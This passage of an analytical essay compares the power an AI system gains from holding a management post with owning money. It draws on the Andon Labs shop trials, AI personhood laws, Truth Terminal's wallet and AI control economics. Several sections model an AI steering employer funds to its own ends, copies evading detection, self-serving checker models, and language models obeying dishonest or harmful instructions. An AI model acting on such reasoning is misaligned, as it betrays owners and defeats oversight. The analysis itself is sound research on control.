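A manager at Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already been held in person. According to Profile, the manager also said that the employee was constantly late and that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, then asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this person. Petersson later admitted that this was a leading question. Luna reviewed the record again, concluded that the warnings had not worked, and recommended ending the person's employment.

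Luna also advised delivering the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but he thought the dismissal was justified.

Press accounts disagree about some of this. The Next Web and Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* report that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. Mint reports that Luna issued no warnings, which fits better with Luna's message that no formal step was on file. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) reproduces Andon Labs' announcement, which names the model as Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web names a different Claude model.

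Luna wrote the rule and made the final recommendation, but Andon Labs prompted the review, supplied the fact that changed the outcome, hinted at the answer, approved the recommendation and carried it out. The company was fairly open about this. Its post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), called the dismissal a single event "where we had to remind her to act".

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies to this case. Andon Labs always had the formal right to dismiss the employee. It also knew about the in-person conversations and Luna did not, so Luna had little real authority over the dismissal. Luna had considerable real authority over purchases of greeting cards, which the company presumably knew and cared less about.

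But Luna's leniency about lateness also meant that the employee kept a job and a wage for months. Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Somebody had spoken to the employee about the lateness, yet the company still left the matter to Luna, which gave an AI system real authority over it during that time.

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading AI models and said that most of them would have done the same. If the replay included the manager's leading question, it shows that the models respond similarly to a strong hint from the owner, but it gives little evidence about whether they would dismiss anyone without one.

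The case also shows how an AI manager can lose compliance without anybody rebelling. The employee was on time for 6 of 23 shifts (26 per cent), but was hardly defying the attendance rule, because Luna had stopped insisting on it. The same thing happened in July, when another employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

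The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, which Andon Labs attributes partly to this lenient management and partly to limited business sense. Petersson expects AI managers to improve, and he was uneasy about it. He said developers increasingly train models to pursue goals and be more ruthless, and that people may not want to live in a future where ruthless systems can fire them.

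### A café, a company and a ministry

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an AI manager called Mona handles purchasing, administration and staff matters. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made the offers. Fortune reports that Petersson says the café has no human decision-makers, although people still do the physical work. It also reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. The café was still part of the company's experiments in August 2026.

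An AI system that hires its own staff probably gets people who are more willing than average to follow its instructions, because applicants who hate the idea of an AI boss can turn the job down. The experiments leave out this advantage, which is smaller if the system doesn't disclose that it is an AI until late in the hiring process, as sometimes happened in San Francisco. Obedience at the shop or the café would therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if an AI system replaced the division manager, whose thousand employees took their jobs expecting to work for people.

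The start-up Skyfall AI has announced a plan that would come closer to testing whether people follow an AI system that is put in charge. It wants to buy an existing company and make an AI system the chief executive. The company's employees would not have chosen to work for a machine, and many would have known the previous boss. Skyfall AI would still own the company and could choose its directors, who could overrule or replace the system. The purchase has not yet gone through, so the system has no employees to direct.

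In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then an AI assistant on the government's website for public services, as his minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts, and that this would make them free of corruption. But Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could sit in parliament, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister rather than appointing Diella as one. Diella could not vote in cabinet, and no civil servant had a legal duty to obey it.

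The National Agency for Information Society, a government body, built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The case did not concern Diella's decisions, but it exposed a weakness in Rama's argument. Although a program has no family business to favor, the people who build it and write its instructions may have one. If officials came to accept Diella's rulings as impartial, whoever controlled the program would benefit from that trust.

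### Whose orders the staff obey

The employees at Andon Market had contracts with Andon Labs, which paid them and had to approve any dismissal. When Luna proposed a warning and the company hinted at dismissal, the company's view prevailed. One could conclude that the employees were obeying Andon Labs all along, and that Luna only passed on its wishes.

Luna decided which greeting cards to buy and who worked on Saturday, and people acted on those decisions. Its power was borrowed in the same sense as that of the division manager, whose authority depends on her company, though Luna had much less of it. If this dependence meant that Luna had no authority, the manager would have none either.

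Luna fits Weber's pure type of official, whom people obey only because of the post, better than most humans do. In July it ran on a newer Claude model than at the time of the dismissal, but it kept its name, post and staff.

A human manager can also build a personal following, as Robert Moses did. A well-liked division manager might take her best engineers with her if the company fired her. An AI manager might win such loyalty, since Suri and colleagues found that some people feel close to ChatGPT, but nothing suggests that Luna had it. Employees who consider their boss a non-entity, or put up with it for the wages, are unlikely to protest if the owner switches it off.

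An AI system can also acquire authority over people whom its owner doesn't pay. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that evaluates edits to Wikipedia and can overrule the volunteers who make them. Contributors objected to its judgments during weeks of public debate before its approval. Its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. The volunteers could have stopped contributing at any time, so their acceptance of the program depended more on legitimacy than on pay. But the program gained that legitimacy through an open debate among people who could have refused to approve it.

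In all these cases an owner or a community could withdraw the system's authority, and the people under it knew this. The system starts to have power of its own when they can't tell whether the owner supports an order. An employee at Andon Market who was told to pay a new supplier would not normally know whether anyone at Andon Labs had seen the instruction. Kerviel's trading partners similarly would not normally have known whether anyone at his bank had seen a trade. Shop staff can ask the company about an instruction they find strange, but the trials give little reason to think they would ask about one that looked routine.

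## Whether an AI system can hold money of its own

The man with $1 million in the bank can sue the bank if it refuses to pay him, but an AI system with the same balance could not, because it is not a legal person. It cannot hold title to money or anything else, sue or be sued, or make a contract in its own name. Andon Labs therefore had to sign the lease for Luna's shop. Anyone who compares an AI system that has authority with one that has capital has to explain what it would mean for an AI system to have capital.

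### What the law allows

Legal persons need not be human. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes natural persons, who are human beings, from juridical persons, such as companies, which have certain legal rights and duties. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, so corporations, ships and cities already qualify and almost anything else could. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights and duties. On either theory, a legislature could let AI systems own property without letting them vote or marry.

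Several American states have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its statute, reprinted in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), also bars the state from granting personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's law, in the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), took effect on 1 May 2024 and defines legal personhood broadly enough to rule out even the limited status that a company has. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a court to strike down Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

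North Dakota and Tennessee have milder laws. North Dakota's definition of "person" began to exclude AI on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). Liebman points out that this only settles how to read the word in the state's statutes and doesn't forbid granting AI personhood. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) lists 28 April 2026 as the date Tennessee adopted a similar definition. The bill's sponsors were worried about robot chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

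Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was still in a Senate committee in May, according to PolicyRisk's *HB 3546* (2026). By June its sponsor was talking about writing new versions of his ideas, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Missouri bill won a committee vote 10 to 0 and then died when the legislature adjourned, according to the legal tracker Ungovr. In Ohio, a House committee held its third hearing on a bill on 13 November 2025 and had held no more by July 2026.

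The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* deals with authority as well as ownership. Under the bill, an AI system could not own or control any property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Everything it earned or managed would belong to the people responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. It also could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to appoint it would be void. If the bill passed, Luna could not lawfully be a manager in Ohio. But Andon Labs could presumably name a human manager who approved whatever Luna recommended, which would give Luna real but not formal authority.

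A single country could change whether an AI system can hold money of its own. According to *From Slaves to Synths?*, there is little doubt that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and other states would then probably recognise it. States already recognise the legal personality of foreign companies.

### Accounts and payment mandates

People who want an AI system to spend money have to use a substitute for ownership, and the simplest is an account that belongs to somebody else. Andon Labs, for example, gave Luna a company credit card and $100,000. The company owns the money and Luna can spend it, but the company or its bank can stop the spending at any time. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which a program can form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. The person or company that uses the program is bound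 by the contract and has to pay.

A payment mandate also leaves the owner with title to the money, but it limits what the system can spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses such mandates. The owner digitally signs a record of what the system may buy, and the other parties to the payment can check it. Suppose a mandate allows up to $200 per purchase and $2,000 a month on office supplies for six months. The system can spend at most $12,000, and the owner can cancel the mandate before the six months end.

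The monthly limit matters as much as the $200 limit on each purchase. Without a monthly limit, a system could make a thousand purchases of $199, much as Jérôme Kerviel built up his position from many small orders.

### Companies without members

A company is a legal person, so it can own money that an AI system directs. If the company has human owners, they can replace the system, just as a division manager's superiors can replace her. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, also requires every director of a corporation to be human.

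The law professor Shawn Bayern argued for a way around this in his 2014 article *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. A limited liability company needs no board, and its members can organise it largely as they like. In his example, someone forms such a company, puts $1 million into it, signs an operating agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then resigns as its only member. Under a 2006 model law that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override.

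If he is right, the company has title to the $1 million and the program decides how to spend it. Nobody has an owner's right to overrule the program, although a court could still act against the company. *Human Indignity* (2018) lists the rights that a program could exercise through a company like this, including owning property, making contracts, having a lawyer, and perhaps paying for political campaigns.

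Bayern's critics disagree about whether his method works. Matthew Scherer doubted in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would accept Bayern's reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought the method worked and was alarmed by it. He expected companies set up this way to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish is a great advantage. He also thought governments would struggle to stop them, because American states often don't know who controls the companies they register and a company can easily move to a state or country with looser rules.

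Banking rules are a practical obstacle too. American banks generally have to identify at least one person who controls a company before they open an account for it, so a company with no such person would have to deceive the bank or go without an account. The state laws against AI personhood may not be an obstacle, because the legal person is the company. Liebman mentions an article by Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of companies run by AI.

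### A wallet and its key

An AI system doesn't need a bank to hold cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency wallet has a private key, which is a long secret number, and anyone who knows it can send the wallet's money to someone else. The computers that record payments check that the sender used the right key, but not who the sender is or whether it is human.

Holding the key gives an AI system control of the money but not legal ownership of it. If a thief copies the key and empties the wallet, the system cannot sue him. The system may also not be the only one with access to the key, because it runs on somebody else's computers, and an operator who can read their memory can usually copy the key. Some chips have a protected area that even the operator cannot read. An operator who stored the only copy of the key there could still switch the system off, but might lose the money.

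Outsiders can stop some payments. Tether and Circle, which issue tokens worth a dollar each, can freeze those tokens in any wallet. An exchange can also refuse to turn cryptocurrency into dollars, and many things an AI system might need, such as electricity or a lease, are hard to buy without dollars.

### The rich chatbot

The best-known wallet of this kind belongs, in a loose sense, to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts jokes and odd religious musings on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released it in 2024. On 9 July that year, the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). The journalist Burt Helm saw the gift as a way to fund Ayrey's project.

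In October someone created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a religion that Truth Terminal had made up from an old internet joke. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, GOAT's supporters coaxed a wallet address out of the bot and gave it nearly two million tokens. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT in its posts, and the cryptocurrency's total market value rose above $400 million. The bot's holdings were then worth more than $832,000, about seventeen times Andreessen's gift.

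But Truth Terminal could not spend any of it. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the bot could only produce text and had no way to create or trade tokens. Ayrey said he managed the wallet himself and would move it to a trust or similar body. He also held 1.25 million GOAT tokens of his own, which he said were gifts. He later arranged a private sale of the bot's Fartcoin tokens on condition that the buyer held them "responsibly", as Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*.

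Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* puts the wallet's peak at around $40 million, mostly in tokens from people who hoped the bot would promote them. This figure is doubtful because the article dates it to April 2024, before Andreessen's gift, and because anyone who tried to sell so many obscure tokens at once would probably have got much less. According to the article, Truth Terminal asked for $1 million to make a film and for money to "buy" Andreessen, and Ayrey decided which of its requests to consider.

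Ayrey compared the wallet to a child star's trust fund. This resembles Means's example of a child who owns a business that a guardian runs. But a child has a legal interest that a court will protect, and she takes charge of the business when she grows up. Truth Terminal has no such interest, and nobody has to hand the wallet over to it. The law does let people set up trusts for purposes such as the care of a pet, and a trust for Truth Terminal might work the same way. The trustee would have title to the money and a duty to spend it properly.

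Truth Terminal had some power, which came from its audience. It had more influence over a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars than over its own $50,000. People sent it tokens because its posts could move prices, and it could post about a token regardless of what was in the wallet.

### Theft, a change of mind and a shutdown

Ayrey managed Truth Terminal's wallet, and much of what people call AI-held money is similar, in that a person or company controls it and lets a system influence or spend it. One test of whether an AI system has more than this is what would happen to the money if something went wrong.

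| Arrangement | The funder wants the money back | A thief takes the money | Somebody deletes the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or mandate | Funder cancels the system's access | Funder can sue | Funder keeps the money |
| Company with human members | Members replace the system | Company can sue | Company keeps the money |
| Company without members | Funder has no owner's right to it | Company can sue, if a lawyer will take a program's instructions | Company keeps the money, with nobody to direct it |
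| Wallet whose key a human also has | Human moves the money | Human with title can sue | Human keeps the money |
| Wallet whose key only the system has | Funder may have a claim but cannot reach the money | System cannot sue | Money may be lost |

A system that uses an account, a mandate, an ordinary company or a shared key has authority over someone else's money, and the funder can withdraw that authority. If only the system knows the key to a wallet, it can defy its funder, which the division manager cannot do for long, but no court will protect its hold on the money as it would an owner's.

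Only Bayern's company would give an AI system both freedom from its funder and legal protection, and its legal basis is disputed. So today, an AI system with "$1 million of its own" would usually have a $1 million budget and a funder who has promised not to interfere. The freedom such promises give can vary widely. A system whose funder never looks at the account may have nearly complete discretion, whereas Truth Terminal had to ask for permission.

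### The argument for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for certain wrongs, as companies can. Their reason is human safety, not the welfare of AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein start from a future in which powerful AI systems and humans have different goals and either side could badly harm the other. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein think humans and AI systems will be in one by default.

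*Beyond Control* argues that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to keep the peace. Humans could break a promise to leave AI systems alone whenever keeping it went against their interests, so the systems would have little reason to rely on it. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason not to attack. Suppose trade is worth $10 billion a year to each side, and a successful attack would bring the attacker $100 billion once but end the trade. If both sides value each year's money 5 per cent less than the previous year's, permanent trade is worth about $200 billion to each side today, twice the gain from attacking.

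AI systems need property and contract rights to work for money, because nobody will work for a payment that the buyer can take back. A court that enforces the contract makes the buyer's promise believable, much as Myerson's council does for a leader's promises to his supporters. The problem already exists on a small scale. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a proposal by Greenblatt and Fish that paying AI systems such as Claude might already make them more helpful in research on their own safety. This works only if the people who promise the money can follow through, but the system cannot take them to court if they don't.

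AI consciousness matters less to this argument than to many legislators. Tony Rost, in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), criticises the state laws because none expires or provides for a scientific review, even though 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some inner experience within ten years. But companies own property without any inner experience, so a legislature could be certain that AI systems have none and still accept Salib and Goldstein's case.

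### Replies

The case for peace depends on how long people have something to sell. If an AI system expected to need human help for only five more years, the trade would be worth about $43 billion to it, less than half of what it could gain by attacking. Even a system that was better than people at everything might pay them to do some tasks so that it could spend its time on more valuable ones. But it would not pay them more than the cost of running another copy of itself, and people might not be able to live on that.

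Legislators worry more about companies that use AI systems to escape responsibility. According to The Regulatory Review, the sponsor of the Oklahoma bill presented it as a way to stop companies from blaming accidents on AI. Suppose a developer gives a system $50,000 of its own, and the system causes $5 million of damage. If the victims can sue only the system, they recover 1 per cent of their losses. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the developer liable as well. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred people who develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

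California's rule doesn't help if the victims cannot find a developer or user to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and has no known owner. It suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and hear a case against the ship itself. A court could similarly seize an AI system's money to pay the people the system had harmed, if someone could access it. This is an argument for giving such systems legal personality mainly so that they can owe compensation.

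It is also hard to say who the owner would be. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that an AI system may run across many servers, sometimes in different countries. If a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model and one of them earns $1,000, the law would have to specify whether the money belongs to the model, to all the copies, or to the copy that earned it, which may stop running a few minutes later.

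Registration could solve much of this. A legislature could require each AI system that owns money to have a name, an address and an account, as it does for companies. But a developer might retrain a system to give its savings back, and a court that looked only at the paperwork would see a valid gift. An AI system's money would be safe from its developer only if the law also limited how the developer could change the system.

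## An AI system with authority compared with one with the same money

Suppose that a company puts an AI system in a post that directs $50 million over five years. The system can steer 10 per cent of the money to ends of its own, the staff carry out 90 per cent of the orders that serve those ends, and it can expect to keep the post for half of the five years. Its capital equivalent is:

$50 million × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.5 = $2.25 million

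The system could do more in this post than with $1 million of its own, but less than a twentieth of what it could do with $50 million. The post would give more power than $50 million only if it came with an organisation that would cost an outsider more than $1.1 billion to assemble.

The 10 per cent figure is high. At the 1 per cent assumed for the division manager, the post would be worth $225,000, so the system would be better off with the $1 million.

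### Which assumption matters most

For each assumption, the table gives the value that would make the post worth exactly $1 million if the others stayed the same.

| | Assumed | Break-even against $1 million | Evidence for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources assigned | $50 million | $22.2 million | Small trials, such as Luna's $100,000 shop |
| Discretion | 10% | 4.4% | No measurements |
| Compliance | 90% | 40% | Several short experiments |
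| Share of the period in post | 50% | 22% | A few months of trials |

Compliance has the best evidence but affects the estimate least. If staff obeyed the system only half as often, the post would still be worth $1.1 million. Nobody has measured discretion, and reasonable guesses differ by a factor of 100. If discretion is 0.1 per cent, the post is worth $22,500. The claim that an AI system would gain a great deal from a post therefore rests mostly on an assumption about how closely people would check the system.

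The $1 million should be discounted too, because no court would protect the system's hold on it. If the system could expect to use only 40 per cent of the money before its funder took the rest back, the money would be worth $400,000 to it, and the post would be better at any discretion above 1.8 per cent. An AI system therefore gives up less than a human would by taking a post instead of money. But $50 million would still be better than the post, even if the system was likely to lose it, unless it could expect to use less than 4.5 per cent.

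A position of authority looks much better for an AI system when compared with a sum of money that is equally hard to get, rather than with the same amount. A company that puts a system in charge of $50 million still owns the money and can stop the spending. If it gave the system $2.25 million to keep, the company would lose that money.

### One system in many posts

Robert Moses held as many as twelve posts at once, about as many as one person can manage. Copies of a single AI system could hold thousands. On the same assumptions, 1,000 copies each holding one such post would have a combined capital equivalent of $2.25 billion.

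Adding up the authority that copies of an AI system hold in different jobs makes sense only if the copies pursue the same goal, and even then only for some purposes. Each copy has to spend its employer's money on its employer's business. A thousand copies could all choose the same supplier of computing power without any one choice looking unusual. But they could hardly build a $2 billion chip factory together, because none could justify paying for a share to its employer.

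The copies would also probably lose their posts together, because if one company caught its copy steering money, every other employer would have a reason to check its own. Catching a dishonest human manager reveals little about managers elsewhere. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance a year of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught in a year is about 10 per cent with ten copies and more than 99.9 per cent with 1,000.

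### Checking machines with machines

Owners who put many AI systems in charge may not have time to watch them. In slides published as the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans asked what happens if human judgement gets worse as a person has to watch more situations. In that case, real authority passes to the machine beyond some number of situations. A paper also called *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that people will leave some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

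Suppose a company has 100 AI managers, each making 50 decisions a day, and one employee who can read 100 decisions a day. She can read only 2 per cent of their decisions, which makes her an extreme case of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior.

But the company could use AI to check all 5,000 decisions. If the checker caught 80 per cent of the decisions that served a manager's own ends, the managers would have very little discretion left. A checker that was a copy of the model it was checking might catch fewer, because it might overlook the same things and share any aims the model had of its own.

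In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect AI to move decisions from local managers to headquarters. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy, because people on the spot hold so much of the useful knowledge. A café manager, for example, knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she can't pass this on to headquarters, Hart and Moore's theory implies that she should own the café and its ovens, because as the owner she will put more effort into learning what sells. If AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, this reason for leaving her in charge disappears.

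Headquarters also has to be able to use the data. In the model, it has *N* local businesses but can handle only *K* of them at once. Where headquarters coordinates the businesses, an extra unit of a manager's effort is worth *λ* times as much as it would be without coordination. A manager who worked without headquarters would keep a fraction *α* of the uncoordinated value. If the businesses are all alike, central ownership is sure to do better when:

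*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 50 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can handle ten cafés, coordination has to make the managers' effort about six times as valuable before centralising is certain to be worthwhile. If AI lets headquarters handle all 50, coordination only has to make their effort about 21 per cent more valuable.

Mrs. Fields Cookies did something like this in the 1980s. Its headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. This is weaker evidence, since chains can grow without taking decisions away from their shop managers,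 and most of the growth came before modern AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because people still do better in rare situations with little data and laws may require a human to decide. But where their argument holds, an AI system in the division manager's post would have less discretion than she has, because headquarters would have nearly as much information about the division as the system did. The greater risk would come from an AI system at headquarters, if the people there stopped checking it.

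### Advice that people already follow

An AI system may not need a post at all if people take its advice. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, compares a system that has formal control over a decision with one that can only make recommendations to the manager who decides. Suppose that the system's choice is right with probability *s* and the manager's with probability *m*, and that the manager follows its advice with probability *r*. If the system only advises, the chance of a right decision is *rs* + (1 − *r*)*m*. If it has control, the chance is *s*. Control therefore adds:

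(1 − *r*)(*s* − *m*)

In one of Gans's examples, a manufacturer is reorganising its supply chain. There is plenty of data, so the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the manager 80 per cent, and she follows its advice 85 per cent of the time. Giving the system formal control raises the share of correct decisions by only 1.5 percentage points. In another example, the company is considering entering a new market and has little data. The system is right 70 per cent of the time and the manager 60 per cent, but she follows its advice only 40 per cent of the time, so formal control adds 6 points. Control also adds more in the second example under Gans's longer formula, which takes into account how well a company's decisions fit together.

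He concludes that an AI system needs formal authority least where its analysis is demonstrably better. Authority also adds little where data is very scarce, because the system then has little to contribute. Authority adds most between these two cases, where the system is already useful but can't yet convince people.

Gans calls the paper a thought experiment. He assumes that machines are better with data and people are better at judgement, and he admits that he extrapolated this contrast from stereotypes. If AI systems are good at judgement too, people may still be slow to believe it, and control would then add a great deal.

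Advice that people follow 85 per cent of the time gets almost as much compliance as the $50 million post, but it gives the system little power of its own. The manager follows the advice because she can see that the analysis is good. If the system recommended a supplier for its own reasons, the same data would help her notice. An adviser gains discretion once people trust its record and stop looking at the analysis.

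Owners may also withhold authority from an AI system that makes better choices than their staff. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) considers an owner who can let either an AI system or a human employee decide. The system's choices are closer to what the owner wants, but the employee can learn things about the options that the system doesn't know. If the system decides, the employee has less reason to learn them, a danger that an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares to falling asleep at the wheel.

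An owner who needs the employee's effort is therefore more likely to let the employee decide. Athey and colleagues find that such an owner will also spend less on making the system reliable, and may even adopt a biased one, because people think harder when they can't count on the system to be right. The same effect made Aghion and Tirole's manager work harder when her superior was overloaded. It lowers the AI system's capital equivalent because the owner leaves some decisions to the employee instead.

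### A post without a right to it

An AI system has no employment contract, so it can't claim notice or compensation when its owner switches it off. The owner may also replace the underlying model without changing the system's name or staff, as Andon Labs did with Luna. If the new model had had different aims, the old one would have lost its power as completely as a dismissed manager.

This could make an AI system's time in office very short. If the company in the example replaced the model after six months, the system would hold the post for a tenth of the five years, and its capital equivalent would be $450,000. Its control could last longer if successive models had similar aims, or if the company came to depend on the system. If replacing it would stop production for two weeks and cost $4 million, the owners would put up with it steering $2 million a year to its own ends for at least a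 couple of years, much as New York's mayors put up with Moses.

### When the subordinates are machines

The AI managers that Andon Labs tested had human staff. If an AI system gave orders to other AI systems instead, neither the belief in legitimacy that Weber described nor fear of dismissal would explain why they obeyed.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how people and machines respond to dishonest instructions in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for somebody else to report ten rolls of a die. The instructor earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number reported, so honest reports would bring about 35 cents and ten sixes would bring 60. The researchers paid 975 other people to follow the instructions and gave the same instructions to language models.

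When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. People were much more likely to refuse and report the rolls honestly, although refusing cost them money. The difference remained when the researchers gave the machines the instructions meant for people and gave people those meant for machines.

The researchers then tried adding warnings. The most effective was a ban on misreporting the rolls under any circumstances, placed at the end of the instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. An owner who relied on such warnings would have to think of each kind of misconduct in advance and make sure the warning reached every subordinate, and an AI manager that wrote its subordinates' instructions could leave the warning out.

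A person in charge may get dishonest results without asking for anything dishonest. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, about 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy when they could set a machine's goal on a dial that ran from accuracy to profit.

Language models are less obedient when an order would hurt somebody badly. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 models in the position of Milgram's participants. Each model was told to press buttons numbered 1 to 12 to give increasingly strong shocks, and a scripted experimenter urged it on up to five times if it refused. In the version closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or 20 per cent, compared with 65 per cent of Milgram's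 participants. Six models never gave it. The result was almost the same, with 61 final shocks, when the experimenter ended by threatening to shut the model down.

Changing what the models could see of their own past actions and comments made more difference. The number of final shocks rose to 105 when the researchers deleted a model's comments from the conversation and left only the record of which buttons it had pressed. Companies often shorten an AI system's records like this to save money. The number also rose, to 101, when the researchers kept the comments but inserted button presses that the model had not chosen. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern is already in the conversation.

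They also noticed that when a model refused, it often ignored the required format for its answer. The software running the experiment treated this as an error and repeated the request, and the model sometimes then complied. If a human clerk wrote "I won't do this" across a form, someone would probably go and talk to the clerk, whereas a program may just repeat the request.

These results may depend on small details. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments on AI systems, reports that some effects appeared only when the researchers named the experiment. It also reports that one sentence describing the model's character could remove or reverse an effect. Milgram's study is famous, so a model may behave as it does partly because it recognises the scene. The models in the die-roll study are also old now, and newer ones might refuse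 more often.

Differences in obedience between models may matter more than the average. In the version of the experiment closest to Milgram's, one model gave the final shock in 28 of 30 trials, while others never gave it. A manager who could choose the model could therefore fill every post with the same obedient one. She could not find 1,000 people as obedient as that model, and if she did, some would change their minds.

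If human staff would refuse half of the orders that served the AI system's own ends, its capital equivalent would be $1.25 million. With machine subordinates that complied with 98 per cent of those orders, it would be $2.45 million, about twice as much. Machines would have a larger effect on discretion, because people who refuse an order often tell someone about it. A clerk who finds out that the steel supplier belongs to the manager's brother may warn the owners. Machines would warn them only if somebody had built them to, although they can keep complete records, which helps owners who read them.

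### What money could buy

If machines can do most work, people with money may also need the consent of fewer others. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI that replaces labour will make factories, data centres and other capital more important relative to people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) States and companies would then have less reason to care about people, and those who already had power would become more effective and harder to displace.

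At present, a rich man who wants something done has to find capable people and persuade them to do it. Suppose that a worker costs $60,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $2 an hour. With $1 million, he could buy about 17 years of human work or 500,000 hours of the AI system's work, which is 250 working years at 2,000 hours each. He also would not have to explain to the system what the work was for.

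In a company, the best argument for the strong form of the claim is that a manager gets a working organisation that an outsider would struggle to assemble. If the outsider could rent one by the hour, the manager's post would lose most of that advantage, and the claim would be weaker. An AI system with its own money would gain even more from this than a rich person, because it could rent copies of itself and would not have to persuade anyone to accept a machine as their boss.

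*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* restates the argument in terms of inequality. If AI does all the work, including starting businesses, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. After ten years of 20 per cent annual growth, someone with $100 million and someone with $1 million would both be about six times as rich, and the first would still have a hundred times as much as the second.

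Economists who study AI's effect on income broadly agree that it will probably shift income from labor to capital. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that typical wages will probably fall to a small fraction of their present share of the economy, although it considers reasons they might not, such as human work remaining scarce and people continuing to value it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think capital's share of income may rise greatly and compare ways of redistributing the gains.

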